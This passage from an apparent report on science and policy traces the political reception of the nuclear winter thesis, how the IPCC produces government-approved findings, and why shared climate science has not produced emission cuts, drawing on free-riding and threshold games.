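Sagan's threshold was harder to defend. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment since released, argued that cooling would worsen gradually as smoke increased, with no point at which one more warhead would abruptly change the climate. Its analysts thought smoke was a better measure than warheads, because the same bomb produces far more smoke over some targets than over others. The low threshold also relied on the TTAPS group's 100-megaton case, which made doubtful assumptions about smoke. A treaty can limit warheads but not how readily the targeted cities burn, so the threshold would have been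 a weak basis for a treaty and works better as a rough warning.

Nuclear winter could also weaken the threat of retaliation. A country that had just lost its missile fields would make the smoke worse by hitting back, and an aggressor might gamble that it would choose not to. Sagan replied that the victim might strike a few cities anyway, or wait months until much of the smoke had fallen. The problem was more serious for NATO, which relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The CIA analysts noted that even a limited European war might conceivably trigger a nuclear winter if the threshold was low, and Gertler thought this would give the allies another reason to doubt American promises. Western officials could therefore dislike the thesis even if they accepted the physics.

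### The Pentagon's answer

Congress took up the subject quickly. In May 1984 Sagan debated Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, about it before members of Congress. Pentagon officials testified to the Joint Economic Committee in July, and *The New York Times* reported that they agreed a nuclear winter was possible. Aleksandrov, the Soviet modeler, also appeared before a congressional subcommittee. Congress then required the Defense Secretary to report by March 1985 on the science, its implications for weapons, arms control and civil defense, and how the Soviet Union was using it.

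In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted that enough smoke could cool the ground but said nobody could predict by how much. He cited a Pentagon-funded study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found over 30 times less smoke from wildfires in July than TTAPS had assumed, and almost 300 times less in January. These estimates were for forests and grassland, but the blackest smoke would come from cities.

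Weinberger concluded that existing policy was sound. He argued that more accurate weapons with smaller yields would start fewer fires, and that even a single layer of missile defense might protect the climate more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept. The administration's proposal would have left each side with 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, for a total of 10,000, five times the top of Sagan's range.

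Weinberger acknowledged that the government had adopted these policies "before such effects were under investigation", so the findings cannot have caused them. *Nature* ran its story under the headline "Pentagon says yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'" The clearest change was in research, where the Defense Department's spending on nuclear winter rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986.

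President Reagan sounded more alarmed than Weinberger. In an interview that *The New York Times* published in February 1985, he said that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no victor because it would wipe out the Earth as people knew it. He recalled that a volcano in the 1800s had brought snow in July and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. But nuclear winter seems to have given him a vivid new reason for a view he already held. He had been saying since 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he had announced his missile defense program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), seven months before the TTAPS group went public.

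In their 1991 review, *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil found that American hawks and doves both responded ideologically to the nuclear winter thesis. Hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons and missile defense. Doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament or a strategy of mutual assured destruction. Rueter and Kalil thought a group in the "pragmatic Center" was more flexible. The thesis fit either program easily because its practical lesson was to start fewer fires, which a government could try to do with fewer bombs, smaller bombs or better defenses.

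### The propaganda charge

In December 1984, CIA analysts assessed how Soviet leaders viewed nuclear winter, without taking a position on the science. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the Soviet research, said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defense minister and a former chief of the General Staff, but the analysts had seen no significant interest from the Soviet military.

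The analysts saw a large propaganda campaign aimed chiefly at foreign scientists, through whom Moscow hoped to influence Western governments. Between August and October 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreign audiences discussed nuclear winter about once a week. Some foreigners arrived at conferences to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report. Soviet scientists admitted errors in private but repeated the same results in public. Soviet officials had apparently vetoed joint experiments that interested some of their own scientists, and Moscow had not taken up proposals to run Soviet and American climate models on the same inputs. The analysts suspected that Soviet leaders feared a milder result, which would embarrass scientists who had described the danger as certain.

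Weinberger repeated the charge in public, as did Goure in the studies he wrote with Pentagon funding. They were probably right that there was a campaign, but a government can publicize a danger it also fears, so the campaign is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. The analysts admitted they did not know the leaders' private views. They even saw reasons for Moscow to worry more than Washington. Winds would carry smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than Soviet smoke to America, and Soviet farming might be more vulnerable.

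Aleksandrov, the campaign's most visible scientist, disappeared in Madrid at the end of March 1985 after attending a conference in Spain on nuclear-free cities. Nobody has publicly established what happened to him, so his disappearance does not help settle whether Soviet leaders believed his results.

The analysts predicted that nuclear winter research alone would not change Soviet forces. They wrote that the science was not yet convincing and, more importantly, that Soviet leaders could see no response to it in American weapons programs. Three months later Weinberger argued that the United States could not relax its standards for deterrence, partly because it could not be confident that the Soviets expected such effects from every attack they might consider. Each government's failure to react had become a reason for the other not to react. Weinberger wanted all the nuclear powers to share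 one understanding of the danger. Joint fire experiments would have been an obvious way to start, but Moscow had apparently refused them.

### What moved Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, later supplied the best evidence that nuclear winter influenced someone with the power to act on it. In 1994, according to an essay by the historian Vladislav Zubok in Boston Review, he recalled taking charge of the nuclear button and said, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" In an interview in 2000, he said that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be to life on Earth, and that knowing this had been a great stimulus to act.

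Both statements are recollections from years later, and Gorbachev had a historical reputation to protect. He seems to have remembered the horror of nuclear winter better than the calculations. In 1994 he also said that one-thousandth of the accumulated weapons could have destroyed all life on Earth. By Sagan's count of nearly 15,000 megatons for the two superpowers, that would be about 15 megatons. Even the Soviet campaign had claimed only that 100 megatons would start a nuclear winter.

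Gorbachev could easily have heard about nuclear winter. Von Hippel writes that Velikhov already belonged to Gorbachev's brain trust in 1983 and 1984, although Velikhov's American contacts did not know it. Some historians conclude that nuclear winter mattered on both sides of the Iron Curtain, but the scientists' influence is easier to trace on other questions. Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, head of the Soviet Space Research Institute, advised Gorbachev on missile defense, which he then called "sheer fantasy" in a 1985 interview. In 1987, von Hippel and three European analysts urged Gorbachev to reorganize conventional forces for defense, and he answered within about a month that their ideas were close to his own. In December 1988 he announced the withdrawal of 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Von Hippel gives scientists a good deal of credit for ending the Cold War, but he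 ties none of Gorbachev's decisions to nuclear winter.

Zubok gives most weight to Gorbachev's wish to reform the Soviet Union. Pursuing parity with the United States had blocked attempts to raise living standards, and Gorbachev wanted to stop the arms race so that he could resume them. Before his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he warned that the Soviet Union would lose another round of that race because "we are at the limit of our capabilities". In the Politburo discussions that Zubok quotes, Gorbachev talks about missile defense, money and public opinion, but not the climate.

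The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 also shook the Soviet leadership. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". But three months earlier, Gorbachev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, so Chernobyl cannot explain that plan. The research on nuclear winter came early enough to be a cause, but the officials who wrote the plan had another motive. Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, and Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat, supported disarmament partly because they thought the United States needed nuclear weapons more than the Soviet Union did.

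At the Geneva summit in November 1985, Gorbachev and Reagan declared that "a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought". Reagan's adviser on negotiating strategy took this for a major Soviet reversal, but according to Zubok, the Politburo had agreed on the point since the 1970s.

The closest contemporary remark to Sagan's argument is one Gorbachev made to Richard Nixon in 1986. He said that the weaker side could explode all its weapons on its own soil, which would be suicide and "a slow killing for the adversary". He may have been thinking of smoke, but he said this after Chernobyl, so he is at least as likely to have meant radioactive fallout.

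Later treaties do not suggest that negotiators had a climatic threshold in mind. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 was meant to cut deployed strategic warheads by about half. Half of the 18,000 Sagan counted would have been 9,000, more than four times the top of his range for the threshold. Nuclear winter probably deepened Gorbachev's revulsion at nuclear war, but there is no good evidence that it changed any particular decision.

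### Publics and war plans

Sagan took the findings to the public in the Sunday magazine *Parade* on 30 October 1983, the day before scientists presented them at a conference in Washington. It is hard to say how much this changed public opinion, because a campaign to freeze the arms race was already large, and three weeks later ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a widely watched film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

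Countries far from the superpowers may have had more to learn about nuclear winter. Sagan argued that a nuclear war could bring down countries such as India and Brazil even if nobody attacked them. The risk gave neutral governments a direct interest in other countries' arsenals, and Sagan thought their diplomatic and economic pressure could be "at least marginally significant".

Military planning changed least, as far as outsiders can tell. Rueter and Kalil noted that the Pentagon had not adopted the changes that analysts proposed in response to nuclear winter. It still wanted large warheads, and its targeting plans still called for attacks on cities. Several notable books on strategy from 1989 and 1990, including Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon, did not mention the subject. The Federal Emergency Management Agency left civil defense policy unchanged until the science improved.

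The CIA analysts suggested watching Soviet civil defense, because leaders who took nuclear winter seriously might stockpile food for about a year rather than the 30 days or so needed to wait out fallout. The analysts reported no such buildup by December 1984 and had no evidence of contact between the Soviet modelers and the weapons designers. But both countries keep their war plans secret, so planners may have considered the climate without any public record.

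### The United Nations panel

Two non-nuclear states, Ireland and New Zealand, proposed an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and the UN committee on disarmament approved it on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the UN had not undertaken such an expert study since the 1980s.

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only China voted in favor. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* lists France, Russia and the United Kingdom as the three opponents, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no, but Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Greece were among those that voted yes. The full UN General Assembly passed *Nuclear war effects and scientific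 research* on 24 December 2024 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions.

Britain's explanation resembles Weinberger's position of 1985. A Foreign Office spokesperson said that nuclear war would be devastating and that "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that", according to BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel because consequences already known*. This is a fair answer to whether nuclear war would be terrible, but it does not address how much soot a given war would produce, how long the cold would last or which countries would starve. Scientists still disagree about all three.

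*Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, describes the panel's task as studying the physical and social effects of a nuclear war at local, regional and global scales, from the first days to decades afterward. The subjects include climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. The panel has 21 members, and the UN General Assembly provided for up to ten days of consultations with outside experts in 2025 and up to ten more in 2026.

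Ana María Cetto, who chairs the panel, addressed the disarmament committee in October 2025. Outside groups have been preparing their own material, including Pugwash, a network that has brought scientists from rival countries together since the 1950s. Its collection *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, published in November 2026, contains papers from a workshop on science and policy held in Stockholm that June.

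The panel is due to report in 2027. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* notes that the disarmament committee decides by majority, whereas other multilateral disarmament meetings work by consensus. This let the panel's supporters create it without Moscow's or Washington's consent, but neither government has committed to accepting its findings.

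## How the IPCC produces findings that governments accept

Unlike the UN panel on nuclear war, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has governments as its members, and they must agree on the wording of its most widely read texts. Later AI panels took the IPCC as a model.

### Why it is intergovernmental

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. They came mostly from developed countries and spoke only for themselves. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, had just helped negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted a climate treaty next. He wrote to the US secretary of state to urge action.

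Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes how American agencies disagreed about the danger and the remedy. The Department of Energy, which had its own rival assessment, said the Villach report could not justify a treaty because it was "not prepared by government officials". The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the science first. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. An "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science appealed to each of them because it involved officials, postponed a decision and made a later treaty more feasible. The World Meteorological Organization's executive council called for one in mid-1987, and the IPCC first met in November 1988.

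Before the IPCC, there was the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a panel of six scientists set up in 1986 with no money and no duty to report to any government. According to *Origin and Design* (2022), Bert Bolin, a member of the panel who later became the IPCC's first chairman, told a skeptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". The same chapter suggests that the United States also wanted more control over any discussion of emission cuts. An American chaired the IPCC's first working group on policy responses, and the United States reportedly used the position to argue that there was no urgency.

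Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that the intergovernmental design had educated many officials about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate. Ripert was recalling a process he took part in, but his claim is plausible because officials who spend a week reviewing a summary sentence by sentence are likely to understand it.

### From outline to approval

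The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors review published studies in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*, the member governments, then numbering 194, agree on the scope, elect the scientific leaders and nominate authors.

Arguments begin with the report's outline. *Governmental Approval* reports that some governments have opposed even the term "fossil fuel" at this stage, because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of warming. Governments and other organizations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected leaders choose among them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise and a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.

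The chosen authors write without government supervision. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments alone review the final draft of the summary. Under an older version of the rules, excerpted in the National Academies' *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, experts normally have eight weeks to comment and never less than six. The 2021 physical science report had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 comments.

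Authors must use standard terms to say how sure they are. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, reflects how much good evidence exists and how well it agrees. Both scales have changed. The guidance for the 2007 report, reprinted in the EPA's *IPCC Principles and Procedures* (2016), also expressed confidence in numbers, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Authors now express confidence only in words.

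Authors can use these terms to give a narrow range with a lower probability or a wider range with a higher one. The 2021 report estimates how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It calls 2.5 to 4°C likely and 2 to 5°C very likely, on the same evidence. The definitions also help keep political argument tied to the evidence, because a delegate who wants to change "very likely" to "likely" has to argue that the probability is below 90%, and the authors can check that against the literature.

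In the final step, governments endorse the report in three ways set out in IPCC (2013). They "accept" the underlying chapters as a balanced account without debating each line, "adopt" the longer part of the synthesis report section by section, and "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Delegates work toward consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The lead authors attend, and the approved text must remain consistent with their chapters.

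### What governments take out

The clearest case of governments cutting a finding for political reasons comes from the 2014 report on reducing emissions. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (Tol, 2022) explains that economists had argued since the early 1990s that sovereign states would struggle to agree on binding emission targets, because each gains from the others' cuts whether or not it makes any itself. Nearly 20 years of negotiations had confirmed this. The penultimate draft of the summary clearly included this conclusion, but government delegates removed it in April. Robert Stavins, a leading author of the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates would approve the passage only after almost three-quarters of its text was cut. That December, at talks in Lima, governments acted on the conclusion they had refused to approve, giving up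 on negotiated binding targets and letting each country set its own.

Tol's other main example is from the second assessment in 1995. Economists had valued the risk of death by what people would pay to reduce it, which made rich people's lives appear to be worth more. India and other poorer countries objected, and the chapter was disowned in the summary. Tol is an economist who has worked on IPCC reports, and most of his complaints are about the treatment of economics. Still, in both of his cases governments objected to text about their own record or about how to count costs, not to the physics of warming. The chapters stayed in print, so approval kept these findings only from people who read just the summary.

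The usual defense of government approval is that a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily deny it later. The most reluctant delegation limits how strong a sentence can be, so a strong sentence that survives shows that even that delegation let it through. When Saudi Arabia lets through a statement about fossil fuels, other governments can quote it back to Saudi Arabia later.

Approving a report binds governments less than defenders of the process suggest. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. At the UN climate conference two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it, though they did not produce a rival account of the science. Line-by-line approval therefore seems worthwhile for physical findings, which governments seldom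 manage to weaken much, but not for findings about whether their own policies have worked.

### Forecasts with the human choices left open

The climate of 2100 depends on how much coal, oil and gas people will burn. Because the IPCC cannot know this, it uses emissions scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures. Each projection is an estimate of how much the world would warm if emissions followed a given path.

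Governments can agree on a physical estimate of how much warming emissions cause while disagreeing completely about who should cut them. The 2021 report estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. If the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year for 25 years, it will emit 1,000 billion tonnes and add about 0.45°C. If it instead cuts emissions from that level in a straight line to zero over those 25 years, it will emit half as much and add about 0.23°C.

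The full projections also include other gases and particles. The 2021 report uses five main scenarios, with warming measured from the late nineteenth century:

| Carbon dioxide emissions | Warming in 2021–2040 | Warming in 2081–2100 | Very likely range in 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to net zero around 2050 | 1.5°C | 1.4°C | 1.0 to 1.8°C |
| Fall to net zero later in the century | 1.5°C | 1.8°C | 1.3 to 2.4°C |
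| Stay near current levels until mid-century | 1.5°C | 2.7°C | 2.1 to 3.5°C |
| Double by 2100 | 1.5°C | 3.6°C | 2.8 to 4.6°C |
| Double by 2050 | 1.6°C | 4.4°C | 3.3 to 5.7°C |

The choice of scenario hardly matters for the first 20 years. By the end of the century, the scenarios' best estimates of warming differ by 3°C, about twice the width of the middle scenario's range, so most of the uncertainty about the distant future is about what people will do.

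The separation is incomplete because someone has to write the scenarios. Tol points out that the main set includes no wars and assumes that poor countries' incomes catch up with those of rich countries. He adds that the highest-emission scenarios rely on a return to coal that might even require mining it in Antarctica. He suspects that developing countries, which are a majority on the panel, would not accept a report that projected economic stagnation for some of them. Many of the people who build the scenarios also assess them.

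A conditional forecast can be true even if its condition is implausible, but readers often forget the condition. Researchers have often described the highest-emissions scenarios as "business as usual", although a chapter of the 2021 report called their likelihood low. This description has been easy for opponents to attack. Carbon Brief's *IPCC Archives* include a May 2026 fact-check of false claims by President Trump about the panel and RCP8.5, an older scenario with very high emissions.

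### From "a decade or more" to "unequivocal"

The wording that governments approved on human influence became steadily stronger. The estimate of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled moved much less:

| Report | What governments accepted about human influence | Stated probability | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural, and clear detection was "not likely for a decade or more" | None | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
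| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66 to 90% | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2007 | They very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | Over 90% | 2 to 4.5°C |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of that warming | At least 95% | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
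| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact | 2.5 to 4°C |

The 2023 synthesis report went slightly further. Its summary, quoted in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023), begins by stating that human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming", which had reached 1.1°C in 2011–2020.

Governments approved these sentences despite having strong reasons to resist them. The administration of George W. Bush, which had rejected the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits, agreed to "very likely" in 2007, and Saudi Arabia and Russia accepted "unequivocal" in 2021. The governments' own scientists and continued warming also contributed to this acceptance. Climate science had a great advantage over the study of nuclear winter, because scientists could check its forecasts against each new year of temperatures.

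### In treaties and in court

The first report appeared in 1990, and on 11 December of that year the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate treaty, according to *A Brief History of the Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The treaty, signed in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, aims to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It does not define "dangerous", which is a value judgment. In *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, write that international assessments were essential in building a consensus that warming was a serious risk. They also write that the United States rejected binding targets largely because of projected economic costs, so the shared science determined the treaty's subject but not how much it required.

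In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments replaced "dangerous" with numbers, agreeing to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* credits the panel's fifth assessment with informing the negotiations. The 1.5°C figure owed more to pressure from small island states, and governments asked the IPCC what that much warming would mean only after they had chosen it.

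The IPCC's 2018 special report found that to stay near 1.5°C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. In 2021 governments meeting in Glasgow put both the 45% and the mid-century date into their agreed text. By the standards set out earlier, this is good evidence of influence, because a specific number from an assessment was included in a negotiated document. But the text only recognized that such cuts were necessary and did not require any country to make them.

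The International Court of Justice went further in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It relied mainly on IPCC reports and noted that the participants, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, agreed these were the best available science. The court also treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the judges did not have to choose between competing accounts of the climate. That may be the most practical benefit of governments having approved IPCC text for 35 years.

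### The panel in late 2026

The United States, which had insisted on government involvement in the IPCC, is now leaving it. *What Is the IPCC?* (Igini 2025) reports that the Trump administration withdrew from key discussions of the next assessment in February 2025. The other governments agreed on the outlines of the seventh assessment that month in Hangzhou, China. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organizations, including the IPCC and the 1992 convention. American scientists can still serve as authors, because organizations other than governments can nominate them. But Washington will no longer share responsibility for the approved wording, so other governments will find it harder to hold the United States to it.

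The remaining members disagree about when to publish. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress every five years, and the next one ends at a summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports finished by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to Basu's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). They say scientists and governments need more time for careful work, review and wider participation. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule, at a meeting in Addis Ababa that the chair, Jim Skea, called a "profound disappointment".

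Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables left on the table:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under any of these options, only the physical science report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The options differ in whether ministers at the summit will also have new reports on impacts and emission cuts. Delay would suit governments that expect those reports to increase the pressure on them. Kenya's position suggests that the workload is also a real concern, at least for countries with few specialists to review thousands of pages. Whatever their motives, governments that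 no longer contest the physical findings can still influence whether the other reports arrive in time for the summit.

The dispute extended to the budget, because some countries thought particular budgets favored particular timetables. Without a budget for 2027, the panel would have had to halt some of its work. At an online meeting in early December, governments agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and put off the timetable again. More than 30 African governments had warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard to attend online. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said the IPCC could continue its work "but under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but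 defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments will return to the timetable in Singapore in March 2027.

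## Why agreement on climate science did not bring agreement on emissions

Annual greenhouse gas emissions have grown by more than half since governments approved the first IPCC report in 1990. They reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which reports on the UN Environment Programme's latest annual review. If every country keeps its current pledges, emissions in 2035 will be 11 to 15% lower than in 2025. They would have to be 45% lower to overshoot 1.5°C of warming by as little as possible and return to it by 2100.

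This gap has several possible causes, and better science could have removed only some of them.

### Free riding

Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for without paying one's own share. Suppose five countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 and yields 1 to each of the five, including that country. If all five cut, each receives 5 and pays 3, for a gain of 2. But a country's own cut returns only 1 of the 3 it costs, so each country does better by not cutting, whatever the others do:

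| Other countries that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

All five therefore refuse and end with 0 when they could have had 2. Even if the five governments appointed a panel, checked every number and approved the results line by line, each would still have the same reason not to cut.

Better science can still change what these governments say. Suppose they had believed that each cut gave every country a benefit of only 0.5. Five cuts would then have left each country worse off by 0.5, so none would have wanted a joint effort. If an assessment raises the benefit to 1, or even 2.5, all five can sincerely endorse a common goal, but none will act on it, because a country's own return from its cut is still less than the 3 it costs. Any figure between 0.6 and 3 has this effect, and the result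 looks much like climate diplomacy since 1992.

Countries that deal with each other year after year can sustain cooperation if each stops cutting emissions as soon as another does. A country that cheats then gains 4 once and nothing afterwards, compared with 2 every year from cooperating, so cooperation is worthwhile for any country that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. But countries that stop cutting also hurt themselves, so with nearly 200 governments the threat is not very believable. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, whose target it was about to miss by a wide margin, and faced no penalty.

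Researchers dispute whether free riding drives climate policy. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2018) reviewed data, archives and interviews and found the evidence weak for such an influential theory. It found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and have done so with and without a treaty that deals with free riding. *Comment* (Kennard and Schnakenberg 2023) replied to this critique, which assumes the theory implies that governments copy each other's policies and do nothing without a formal agreement. The five-country game supports neither implication. Cutting emissions is the worse choice for a country whatever the others do, so the game gives no reason to expect copying. A country will also act alone when a measure's domestic benefits exceed its costs, as may happen when it closes a coal plant that poisons a nearby city.

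The criticism therefore does not refute the theory, but this is partly because the theory is hard to test. Aklin and Mildenberger also point out that conflict within countries over who bears the costs would produce much the same behavior.

### Who should pay

The countries in the game are identical, while real ones differ in wealth, past emissions and income from fossil fuels. The IPCC's findings did not settle how to divide the costs among real countries, and in some ways intensified the dispute. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so a tonne from 1926 counts about as much as a tonne from 2026. The United States has produced roughly a quarter of all fossil carbon dioxide so far. China produces 32% of annual emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Nobody seriously contests either figure, but they support different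 ways of dividing the costs.

The same research puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Divided equally among the world's people, that is about 18 tonnes each. At present rates of fossil emissions, an average American would use up that share in about 15 months and an average Indian in about eight years. Governments that want equal shares and governments that think such a division would be ruinous can both argue directly from the same science.

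In July 1997, before there was a treaty to consider, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required new limits from rich countries without also requiring them from developing countries in the same period. The preamble cited a projection that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015, and it did not dispute climate science. Senators treated the projection as a reason not to exempt developing countries, which replied that they had historically caused little of the damage.

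The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, required industrialized countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It set no limits for developing countries, as those countries had wanted. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. The Senate's Byrd–Hagel resolution fits the distributional explanation, but it also fits free riding, since the senators may have feared paying for cuts while competitors paid nothing.

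At Copenhagen in 2009, governments stopped trying to divide the burden by treaty. The accord named a limit of 2°C, let each country choose its own pledge, and promised poorer countries $100 billion a year by 2020. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), the pledges virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the limit.

The climate conference of November 2026 in Antalya, Turkey, makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart. The Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an "Antalya pact" to sum up the meeting. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries complained that climate finance had progressed too little and that a proposed $120 billion target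 for helping them adapt was still undecided. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) also describes widening rifts over equity and historical responsibility.

*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) gives a more hostile account of the European position. It was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. It reports that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance and on the EU's carbon border tax.

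Disagreement over who should pay explains the failure at Antalya better than free riding does. Texts of this kind do not oblige any particular country to cut emissions, so a government that only wanted to free ride would have signed without intending to keep its promise. But governments will hold up a conference for two days over a phrase if they expect it to affect who pays later, through loans, trade rules or lawsuits. Free riding may still explain why pledges are so small.

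The conference agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Some of the main agreements, on help for workers and for countries struck by disasters, were limited or procedural.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Climate change may also have thresholds, such as a temperature beyond which an ice sheet collapses. A threshold changes countries' incentives. If countries know exactly how much they must do to avoid a catastrophe, and every country's share is essential, a country that shirks brings the catastrophe on itself. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes this as nature enforcing the agreement.

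Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player received €11, enough to buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost about €15 from a separate fund. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, knowing that neither was binding. In the uncertain versions, a spinning wheel determined the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both after the players had bought their chips.

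| What the players knew | Loss per player | Chips needed | Average proposal | Average bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold | €15 | 150 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | €10 to €20 | 150 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | €15 | 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In a game where players had to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe, uncertainty about how bad it would be made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it ruined cooperation. Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed more chips than the other players but bought about half as many as they did. In the first version of the game, each of the two failures happened because one player broke a pledge.

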